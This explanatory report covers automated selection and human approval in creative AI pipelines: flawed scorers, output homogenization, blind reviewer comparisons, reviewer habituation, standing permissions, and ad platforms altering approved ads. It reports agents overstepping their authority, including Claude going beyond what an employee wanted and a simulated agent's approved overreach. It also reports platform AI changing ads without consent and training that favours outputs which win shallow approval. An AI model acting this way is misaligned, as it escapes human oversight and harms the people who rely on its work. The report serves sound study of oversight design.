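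*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and a flawed score. As the number of candidates rises, the true quality of the selected output climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The numbers are artificial, but the example shows why a team can't assume that quality will keep rising as it adds candidates.

Developers sometimes train image models to earn high scores from a preference scorer. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes how this can raise scores while people judge the images to be worse. Here the failure comes from training rather than selection, but it exploits the same weakness in the scorer. An image model trained this way may be a bad match for a selector that uses the same scorer.

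Using several scorers together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it in earlier experiments cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). A team can also check its own limit. For a sample of briefs, it generates 64 candidates and records the selector's pick from the first eight and its pick from all 64. Reviewers then compare the two without knowing which is which. The picks will be the same for about one brief in eight, and the team can leave those briefs out. If reviewers don't clearly prefer the picks from 64, the extra 56 images are costing money for no visible gain. The same check is worth running on critic loops, since every retry is another chance for a bad image to pass.

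### When all the choices look alike

A selector can choose a good candidate for every asset and still produce a repetitive campaign, and nobody looking at one asset at a time would notice. Suppose a quarter of all candidates have a warm sunset look, and the selector picks that look whenever it is available. With eight candidates per asset, there is a 90% chance that at least one has the look, so about 18 of the 20 assets will end up with it. Reviewers with no preference for or against sunsets would have chosen about five.

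Research on this effect began with AI-assisted writing. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers given AI-generated ideas produced stories that evaluators rated as more creative but that were more alike. Later studies found similar patterns in brainstorming and collaborative writing. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) extends the finding to websites that people built with a shared AI tool. Most of the builders ended up with similar sites, and they were the least able to see the similarity.

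Using several generative models is only a partial safeguard. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 each produced repetitive outputs that also resembled those of the other models. These models are old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A single selector can also undo the variety that different generators provide. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) traces the general idea to earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on the same model and their decisions, including their mistakes, become correlated.

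Where a person joins the process seems to matter more than whether one is present. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 333 participants and 427 stories, using a chain of planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Chains run entirely by AI produced more creative but less varied stories than chains run entirely by people. Having a person do the planning in an otherwise automatic chain kept the creativity and restored some of the variety. A human reviewer added much less variety. Human revisers added more, but their stories were rated less creative.

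Online participants wrote these short stories, and the reviewers commented on drafts instead of choosing among candidates. The studies of stories and websites also mix the effects of AI generation and AI assistance, and none isolates the effect of automatic selection. The sunset arithmetic shows how selection could narrow the range of a campaign, but the size of the effect in real creative pipelines is unknown.

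A team can check whether the selector's choices are less varied than its reviewers' by putting the selector's 20 choices on one sheet and 20 of the reviewers' on another, then asking people who haven't seen the campaign which set is more varied. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline, comparing the similarity among AI outputs with the similarity among human work on the same task. Some similarity is desirable in a campaign because a brand needs to be recognisable, and the human set shows how much the team would have chosen.

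### Running a blind comparison with the house reviewers

Override records alone can't show whether reviewers would have made the selector's choice themselves. If reviewers accept that choice 95% of the time, they may agree with it, or they may accept it because they saw it first. A blind comparison rules out the second explanation because reviewers choose between candidates without knowing which one the selector picked.

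Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, offer a useful model. They asked professional designers which of two sets of work they would hand to the client, hid the names of the systems and allowed ties. Huang and colleagues also placed the designs on the left or right at random. A team could adapt these methods as follows:

1. Write down whose choices the selector should match, the question the reviewers will answer, and the result that would justify trusting it. "Which would you send to this client?" is better than "Which is better?"
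2. Collect past briefs in the same proportions as the team's normal work. Generate candidates with the current settings and save all of them before the selector removes any.
3. Draw two candidates at random from each brief. Set aside pairs in which one has an obvious fault, such as a misspelled brand name, and report them separately, because easy pairs push the score up.
4. Remove filenames, scores, flags and any other hint of the selector's opinion. Put the candidates on the left or right at random.
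5. Have reviewers choose alone, with ties allowed, after a few practice pairs. Give some pairs to two reviewers, and show some pairs to the same reviewer again on another day with the sides swapped.
6. Run the selector on the same pairs with the prompt, criteria and weights it uses in production. If it compares images directly, ask in both orders and count contradictory answers as half.
7. Leave out the pairs that reviewers called ties, report how many there were, and calculate agreement on the rest. Break the result down by reviewer and type of asset as well.

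The duplicate pairs in step 5 are needed to interpret the result. If the reviewers agree with one another 60% of the time, a selector that agrees with them 58% of the time does about as well as a colleague. If they agree 80% of the time, the same selector is missing most of the differences they notice. A reviewer who often reverses their own choices on the second day has no firm preference for the selector to learn.

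Random pairs test the whole ranking, but the pipeline uses only the top of it. A second round should therefore compare the selector's top choice from all eight candidates with a random one of the other seven. A selector that chooses no better than chance will win about half of these comparisons. A third round can compare the selector's top choice with the one a reviewer picked from the same eight, with a different reviewer judging. If the selector's choice wins about as often as it loses, letting it choose probably won't lower quality much, at least for that kind of asset. None of these rounds measures how well reviewers catch faults, which requires placing known faults in the queue (seeded errors).

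### How many pairs the test needs

A small test can easily make a useless selector look good, or a decent one look useless. When the true agreement is 0.5, the standard error, which measures how much the result will vary by luck, is:

```
standard error = square root of (0.5 × 0.5 / number of pairs)
```

Telling 0.54 from 0.50 takes about 600 pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.05, so a result of 0.54 could easily be due to chance. With 600, it is 0.0204, and 0.54 is then 1.96 standard errors above 0.50, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

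Even that assumes the test result is exactly 0.54. If the selector's true rate is 0.54, about half of all tests with 600 pairs will come out lower and miss the threshold. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of meeting it.

| True agreement | Pairs needed if the result equals the true rate | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|
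| 0.54 | 600 | 1,225 |
| 0.58 | 150 | 305 |
| 0.61 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.77 | 14 | 25 |

A team that would only delegate to a selector with agreement of 0.61 or better can therefore start with 160 pairs. If the result can't be distinguished from 0.5, the selector is probably not good enough for that team, and there is little reason to collect another thousand comparisons to find out whether it is slightly better than chance. Any breakdown of the results needs enough pairs in each group. Splitting 160 pairs among four asset types leaves 40 for each, which is enough to detect very poor agreement on one type but not to compare the types.

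The pairs must also be independent. The campaign's 160 candidates make 560 possible pairs, nearly the required 600, but they come from only 20 briefs, and each candidate appears in seven pairs. One odd brief could affect 28 results. Having five reviewers judge the same 120 pairs doesn't produce 600 independent pairs either, although it does show more clearly how much the reviewers disagree. The safest plan is to use one pair per brief. If there aren't enough briefs, the team can use several pairs from each and have an analyst calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole briefs instead of single pairs.

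The work is manageable for still images. Designers in the study by Peng and colleagues judged 600 pairs in about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair. One of the panels in the study by Zhu and colleagues spent about 13 hours per person on 1,920 pairs, or about 24 seconds per pair, including time to learn the task. At those speeds, one reviewer would take between an hour and a half and four hours to judge 600 pairs, plus extra reading time if every pair has a new brief. For 30-second videos, watching both candidates takes a minute, so 600 pairs would take ten hours and 160 would take less than three.

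## How approval becomes routine

A selector that does well in a blind comparison gives its reviewers a reason to look less closely. As they keep finding few faults, they spend less time on each approval. Then someone tells the system to stop asking about the kinds of work that never cause trouble, and eventually the team drops the approval gate. Each step makes sense to the people taking it. Nobody seems to have followed a team through the whole process, but researchers have studied most of its steps, usually with coding agents, which write and run software and ask a person to approve their commands.

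### Good systems leave little to catch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on automated factories and aircraft, explains why watching a reliable machine is hard. An engineer automates a process because the machine controls it better than a person, then asks a person to make sure that the machine is working properly. According to the experiments Bainbridge cites, after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a classic remedy, but they can copy down numbers without taking them in, just as a reviewer can click "approve" without considering the output.

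Reviewing skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge argued that operators learn a process by controlling it and seeing what happens, and reported a concern that plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits wouldn't have. Creative teams may now be in the same position. An art director who spent ten years choosing photographs knows roughly what the candidates a selector rejected could have looked like, but someone who has only ever approved the selector's picks may not. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

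Rare faults are also easier to miss. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching a display for a target miss it more often when it is rare, for example when it appears in one display out of 100 instead of one in two. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this problem.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied why people miss rare targets. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct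 effect. A long run of sound assets may therefore make review worse largely because the reviewer gets bored.

This matters because a good automatic check makes faults rare. Suppose that one candidate in ten in the example campaign has an obvious fault, and that the selector ignores faults. On average, two of the 20 chosen assets will then be faulty. A check that stops 90% of faulty candidates, and no sound ones, cuts this to 0.22 per campaign, or about one fault every four or five campaigns. Suppose also that the reviewer misses 10% of faults when they are common and 40% when they are rare (both rates are invented).

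| Arrangement | Faulty assets per campaign before review | Faults the reviewer stops | Faults published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Automatic check, then reviewer | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Automatic check only | 0.22 | None | 0.22 |

With both the automatic check and the reviewer in place, the team publishes fewer faults than before, even though the reviewer has become much worse at finding them. The reviewer now stops only one fault in every seven or eight campaigns, so a manager could reasonably ask what the review is for. Removing it would more than double the number of published faults. That might still seem harmless, because the number would only return to about where it was before the automatic check arrived. The calculation leaves out taste and any kind of fault that the check doesn't look for.

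### Approving without looking

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code written by AI agents, found signs of this decline. As reviewers approved more of the agents' work, they wrote 28% fewer comments on specific lines, and larger rises in approval tended to go with larger falls in commenting. The paper considers whether the agents had earned more trust, the reviewers had a growing backlog, or approval had become a habit. It favours habit, on the grounds that reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. That argument isn't conclusive, since good reason to trust an agent is also good reason to check it less, and the paper concedes that some of the reduction may have been rational.

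The time from submission to decision rose in the same data, most likely because work waited longer in the queue while the review itself got shorter. A manager who tracked only turnaround times could conclude that reviewers were taking more care.

Agent users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile, and some kept prompting and approving but paid attention only to whether the final result worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, reports that people became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

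The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Neither post describes the sample behind its figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

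### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people would stop a clearly dangerous command, so Anthropic tested that separately. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

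The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's AI classifier, which can approve or block an action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
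| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second opinion would have helped most. A team that puts a person behind an automatic check shouldn't assume that the two will make unrelated mistakes.

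Fatigue seems to explain only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. Since testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early on, shorter queues alone would not have made them good reviewers. Perhaps they brought the habit of approving from their normal work, or didn't recognise the danger. The study's results fit either explanation.

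*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and becomes less attentive with each approval request. In the model, safety is highest when some actions, but not all, require approval. Beyond that point, the attention lost to another request outweighs the benefit of reviewing one more action. Because the reviewer is a mathematical model, teams can't copy its optimal request rate.

The setting may have made Anthropic's testers look more careless than they would be at work. They were doing somebody else's tasks in a throwaway environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything of theirs. But knowing that somebody was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session, rather than the same people as they got tired.

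Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and the automated check lets the agent work longer without interruption. According to the same announcement, business users of the check ship about 25% more code changes. Still, other research is consistent with the result. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe but points out that the check still misses 11% of the commands.

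The check may miss a larger share of real mistakes. Anthropic earlier tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let 17% through. That sample is small, and Anthropic has since changed the check. In both of its posts, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### From one approval to a standing permission

Standing permissions, which are rules that let the system skip future approvals of a certain kind, had become common in Claude Code well before August. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program, since a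 Python program can do almost anything. About 62% had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Many people seem to choose "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompt in front of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage. A person wants to deal with one request, but the button approves later ones too. In the ordinary design that the researchers used for comparison, it gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. In a creative pipeline, a reviewer tired of approving resized banners might click it for the image tool and so let the agent create new images without approval as well.

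Automatic approval sometimes ends badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Because the analysis covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval works well.

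In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Part of its case for ending the prompts was that users approved nearly all of them. Those approvals counted as evidence whether or not users had read the prompts.

### Two readings of a high approval rate

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether approval has stopped working or people are sensibly delegating safe work. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts and a reviewer who never looks will approve 100%. A team that sees only the rate would need thousands of decisions to tell the two reviewers apart, and it would learn of the difference from incidents long before that.

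Routine approval may well be sensible delegation. The users who approved 97% of commands also rejected 39% of plans, so they were clearly paying attention at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used an AI classifier on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Approving individual commands is mostly a decision about how to do the work.

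Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

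The interruptions are weaker evidence of close oversight than they seem. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because people had enough help to continue on their own. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. A count of interruptions also doesn't include the mistakes that users let through.

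The tester study is the main evidence that approval had stopped working, because it tested people on commands with a known answer. Anthropic adds some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison doesn't prove that the check caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and people who do risky work may prefer to approve commands by hand.

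Both readings are probably partly right. Users were right to notice that most commands didn't need a person's approval, but it was a mistake to expect them to still recognise the one that did. Delegation is sensible if something else will stop that command, but there may have been nothing else in the quarter of sessions that started with permission checks bypassed. Similarly, a creative team can reasonably stop reading its approval requests if a tested check covers the same faults, but it should then stop counting those clicks as human review.

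### When approvals become training data

Weak approvals could also change the system that receives them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired or disengaged person approves an agent's work without examining it.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign that the work was good, and uses it to evaluate or train the agent.
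3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Those outputs give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval and hopes that it reflects careful scrutiny. But the loop is an argument from a position paper, and no one has measured it from start to finish in a working product. The third step has the best support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them more than other people would. They also note that developers are moving towards training on feedback from AI models. This would make human approvals matter less to training, but also remove a source of correction.

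The loop can occur when a creative pipeline retrains its selector on its own approval log. Suppose the reviewer in the example campaign studies five of the 20 picks, rejects one, and clicks through the other 15. The log shows 19 approvals and one rejection, but only four of those approvals reflect the reviewer's taste. The other 15 reinforce the selector's own choices, so it mostly learns to repeat them. If the reviewer works from thumbnails, the selector may also learn to favour images that look good at thumbnail size. Choices from blind comparisons are much safer training material. A buyer should ask the vendor whether its selector learns from approval logs or blind comparisons.

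One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks for authorisation. By that distinction, the objection has some force at the recommend stage, where the reviewer still compares results, but much less at the pick stage and none at the proceed stage.

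### What carries over from coding to creative work

Anthropic could score its testers because the right response to a dangerous command is to refuse it. Obvious creative faults, such as a misspelled brand name, also have a right response, so a team can measure how many of them a person stops, do the same for an automatic check, and give the job to whichever does better. The 89% figure doesn't carry over to creative work because it describes one company's check on one kind of command.

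Scoring fails for taste because there is often no right answer, as the disagreements among professional designers showed. A vendor that claimed to catch 89% of tasteless images would have to specify whose taste it meant. Fault-catching is therefore much easier to hand over to an AI than judgments of taste, and good results at catching faults don't justify handing over those judgments too.

Creative reviewers have some advantages over programmers, even at catching faults. A still image shows what the audience will see, while a short command can hide almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. People checking images may well catch more than 13.6% of obvious faults. The advantage is smaller for video and sound, because a thumbnail can hide a fault just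 as a command can, and the reviewer has to play the whole file to find it.

The workload also differs, since a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. The example campaign has only 20 approvals at the pick stage, but adapting it for ten markets would raise that to 200. The drop among testers after 50 prompts is a reason to watch for fatigue in a queue of that size, but it isn't evidence that image reviewers will tire at the same point.

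Participants in the rare-target research looked at pictures, so in that respect it is closer to creative review than the coding studies are. But they knew exactly which shape to look for, while a reviewer of AI-generated video looks for any of dozens of possible faults, some of which no one on the team has seen before. Dewis and colleagues also expect that the effect of mind wandering may differ with complex images.

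The gap between rejected plans and rejected commands may be the most useful hint for creative teams. People seem to push back more on the direction of the work than on each small step, so a reviewer might think carefully about the message or the lead character and very little about the fortieth banner. No one has shown why plans get more attention, though they come up less often, are easier to read, and arrive before anyone has invested in the result. Relying on plans also carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A marketing director who has argued over a storyboard may similarly feel that the finished video needs only a glance.

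The hopeful picture of experienced users who watch and step in is the hardest part to apply to creative work. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as making it, the company expects this kind of supervision to develop more slowly or take another form. An art director has no test suite to show that this month's images are duller than last month's. Someone who approves a bad command may see something break and learn to be more careful. If a reviewer approves a dull image, the campaign still runs as planned, and because the discarded candidates are never used, neither the reviewer nor the client finds out whether one of them would have been better.

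## Finding the settings that let work through without approval

Even a careful reviewer can't stop a change made after the review. The best-known examples come from advertising platforms, which are the last stage of many creative pipelines. After a company approves and uploads an ad, the platform's AI may crop the picture, rewrite the text or generate a new version. Creative tools have similar settings, such as Luma's automatic retries, so an audit should cover both the pipeline and the places where its work ends up.

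### Three ads that changed after upload

In 2025 and 2026, three retailers complained that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had run AI-made versions of their ads without their approval. *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises what True Classic, an American clothing brand, told Business Insider. Snag Tights, a British brand, spoke to Marketing Brew for *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* and to Parisi for *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (2026). REI, an American outdoor retailer, gave Fast Company a statement that PPC Land (2026) reports.

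| | True Classic, 2025 | Snag Tights, 2025 to 2026 | REI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the brand chose to run | Its best-performing ad, showing a young man in a matching fleece set | Pictures by paid photographers and artists, with models of many sizes | A photograph from a real shoot by Van Rysel, the bicycle's maker |
| What changed | An AI-generated grandmother in an armchair replaced the man | AI made some models thinner and replaced Black models with white women | AI redrew parts of the bicycle |
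| What the audience saw | The grandmother, for several days | Altered ads, including a woman with three legs | A bicycle with a second set of handlebars behind the saddle, for about a week |
| Who noticed | Customers | Customers | Reddit and Instagram users |

Meta responded to the True Classic story by saying that advertisers who use its full image generation feature can review the images before the ad runs. Bryan Cano, the brand's head of marketing, says he didn't get a preview. Both statements could be true if the image came from another feature, but the public reports include no settings or logs that would show what happened.

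The two accounts of the Snag case differ on dates. Marketing Brew reports that the brand began noticing AI changes in the summer of 2025, while Parisi, writing in late February 2026, puts the discovery about a month before then. Perhaps the brand saw small changes in the summer and customers complained about larger ones in January. They also differ on the remedy. In one account, Meta turned off AI testing for Snag's account at the brand's request. In the other, Meta told Brie Read, Snag's founder, that it had turned the feature off for all advertisers.

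REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI personalisation tool, but didn't name the tool. PPC Land says it could have been Dynamic Media, which chooses between a product's images and videos. According to TechSpot, Van Rysel confirmed that the original photograph came from its shoot and said it had not made any later versions. The ad began running around June 15, and REI removed it on June 22, the day Fast Company reported on it.

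Almost any reviewer at a bicycle retailer would have rejected that picture. Shorter queues and better training wouldn't have helped, because by REI's account nobody there knew the tool was on.

### Why there is no failure rate

These cases show that unapproved changes can reach the public, but not how often they do. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of ads that Meta's AI altered and the number that came out wrong, and no public source gives either figure. According to PPC Land, nearly two million advertisers use Meta's generative features, but comparing the three cases with that total wouldn't give a meaningful rate, since most bad ads never make the news and some go unnoticed.

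Press coverage also overrepresents problems. Business Insider reporters spoke to eight advertisers and agency executives in 2026 for an investigation summarised in The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. All eight described cleaning up after Meta's AI as routine, but people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. An executive at Iced Media, an agency that represents many beauty brands, told Parisi that she had seen no other case of AI ads running without the advertiser's consent. Her agency is an official partner of Meta, so she isn't neutral either.

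The cases are also a poor guide to who usually notices a bad ad first, because the ones companies catch before they run are rarely reported. Drecksler describes one exception, in which the e-bike company Lectric caught an AI-made ad of a car flying through clouds before it ran.

Meta isn't the only platform to attract such complaints. Parisi cites an IGN report that the game publisher Finji accused TikTok of running AI-generated ads without Finji's approval, including one that depicted a Black character in a way Finji called racist and sexualised. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the REI ad in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash*. A list of incidents leaves out altered ads that looked fine and any that sold more than the originals.

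### What Meta documents and what advertisers report

On paper, Meta's controls are fairly strict. Advertisers who create ads through Meta's programming interface could once accept a bundle of changes with a single choice. In January 2025, Meta (2025) replaced the bundle with individual features for new and edited ads. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* now lists 18 of them, from brightness adjustments to AI-generated backgrounds. Only one, which fits images to different ad spaces, is on by default. An ad with a generative AI feature turned on must start out paused, and the advertiser is supposed to preview it before activating it.

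That procedure is an incomplete approval gate because only eight of the 18 features support previews. The other ten include AI-generated stickers, automatic translation and the feature that is on by default. The guide covers only the programming interface, and the defaults in Ads Manager, the website many advertisers use, may differ.

Meta has also changed ads that were already running. In November 2025, a banner in the ad dashboard read "We turned on 1 enhancement for active ads" (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The enhancement shows information from the advertiser's website to people who look at an ad for a few seconds. Meta lists it as opt-in, but the banner is good evidence that Meta turned it on for advertisers. Other details come only from forum posts. Some advertisers wrote that they had already disabled AI testing, and some that the change was missing from the campaign history that records their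 own edits.

Reports of settings switching themselves back on also rest on advertisers' word, though there are a lot of them:

- Rok Hladnik, whose agency manages about $100 million a year in Meta advertising, said that a setting for automatic adjustments turned itself on at random. According to Drecksler, the agency sets aside several mornings a week to check that AI changes are still off.
- The agency Formada Social wrote that AI features came back when it duplicated approved ads, and then generated new visuals, as Marketing Brew reports.
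- In EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*, an executive blamed bugs for turning on features that are off by default, and said that most of 15 clients were affected.
- Two advertisers in AdExchanger's *Meta's Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025) said that Meta had enabled a price and promotion tool they hadn't asked for, which sometimes revived old sale prices. Another agency head said that Meta's AI had advertised a 100% discount after finding codes meant for free gifts.

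Some of these advertisers may have turned off the wrong setting. In 2024, Jon Loomer Digital, a training site for Meta advertisers, described at least three places to check: the features on each ad, an account setting for testing new features, and a slider on another page for "automatic adjustments", which could include changes to creative work. These controls are separate. Jon Loomer Digital quotes Meta's note beside the test setting, which states that turning it off won't affect the advertiser's other creative preferences. An account that joins the tests also joins later ones automatically unless someone opts out of each.

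Confusion probably doesn't explain everything, since an agency that checks several mornings a week should know where the switches are. But an advertiser needs dated copies of its settings to tell a bug from a missed switch or a newly added feature.

Meta's general reply is that advertisers are in control. Simone Levien, a spokesperson, told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time and that the tests use a small share of ad impressions, or individual showings. Jon Loomer Digital reports that the account setting puts that share at under 5%. Read, however, described it to Parisi as 5% of an advertiser's ads. In the example campaign, 5% of the ads would be one asset out of 20, while 5% of impressions could include altered versions of all 20.

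Altering only a small share of impressions limits the damage but makes it harder for the advertiser to spot. If 5% of impressions, chosen at random, are altered, someone who looks at the live ad ten times has a 40% chance of seeing an altered version, and would need 59 looks for a 95% chance. With a million impressions, the audience would see up to 50,000 altered ads, so it isn't surprising that customers noticed first. Levien's answer also covers only tests, and it isn't clear that the True Classic and REI changes were tests.

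In 2026, Meta told Business Insider that advertisers must review what the AI produces under Meta's terms. Advertisers can do that when they are shown a preview, but not when a feature has no preview or they don't know it is on.

### Google's generated text

Google openly documents a setting that lets text run before approval. Performance Max campaigns place ads across all of Google's advertising services. Their text customization feature is on by default, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*. It writes headlines and descriptions using extracts from the advertiser's web page and generative AI. The new text runs only if Google predicts that it will do better than the advertiser's own.

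Text can run before the advertiser sees it. Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*, which covers the same feature in search campaigns, describes new text as "eligible to serve when generated". The Performance Max page describes no approval step either. Google also refreshes the text at least every 48 hours, so a four-week campaign would have at least 14 refreshes after the advertiser's original approval. This is the proceed stage, although the advertiser can see the results afterwards.

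Google provides these controls and reports:

| Tool | When it helps | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch for each campaign | Before or after text runs | Stops Google from adding its own text |
| Text guidelines | Before | Exclude certain words and set the tone |
| Asset report | After | Labels Google's text "Automatically created" in Performance Max |
| Combination report | After | Shows which pieces of text ran together |
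| Removal of single items | After | Takes out one headline or description |

The text guidelines restrict copy but don't require anyone to approve it. An advertiser that excludes the word "free" could still get a headline offering something "at no cost". The guidelines also may not be available in every account. PPC Land (2026) described them in August as a pilot with a limit of 25 excluded terms, while Technology Therapy's *How AI Is Changing Meta and Google Ads*, an agency's blog post, dates their worldwide release to February.

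The same August report covers a clear case of silence being treated as consent. On August 5, Google emailed advertisers that it would start moving certain search campaigns to AI Max, its package of AI features for search ads, on September 1. Advertisers had 27 days to respond. The move applied only to campaigns that used either of two older settings, and Google said the new configuration would closely mirror the old one.

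Campaigns that had used automatically created text would keep that feature and also get search term matching, which widens the range of searches that can trigger an ad, so their new settings would not closely match their old ones. These advertisers had agreed to let Google write text, and unless they acted, Google would treat that as agreement to show their ads on more searches too. They could turn the matching off for each group of ads, switch off the old setting before the deadline, or move to AI Max themselves. The other campaigns, which had used a campaign-wide keyword setting, would get search term matching but no generated text by default.

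Meta's written procedure for AI features is stricter than Google's because it includes a preview before publication. Yet the advertisers in The Next Web's summary said Google had largely avoided Meta's worst failures. This may be partly because an awkward headline attracts less attention than an ad showing a woman with three legs. Buyers need to check what a platform publishes as well as its documentation.

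### Nine settings to look for

Each of these settings has a legitimate purpose, so the aim of an audit is to find which ones a team accepted without meaning to.

| Setting | Legitimate purpose | How it fails | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on by default | Saves setup time and helps users who would never find the feature | The team uses it without deciding to | Everything that is on in a brand-new account or project |
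| Opt-out by individual feature | Lets a team keep automatic cropping but refuse generated people | One missed switch is enough to let changes through | How many switches there are, and on how many pages |
| Automatic enrolment | Delivers improvements without asking every customer | Consent given last year covers a feature launched today | Wording such as "new enhancements", and banners about changes already made |
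| Settings that return in copies | Brings copies into line with the current software | The copy of an approved ad behaves differently from the original | Differences between an original's settings and its duplicate's |
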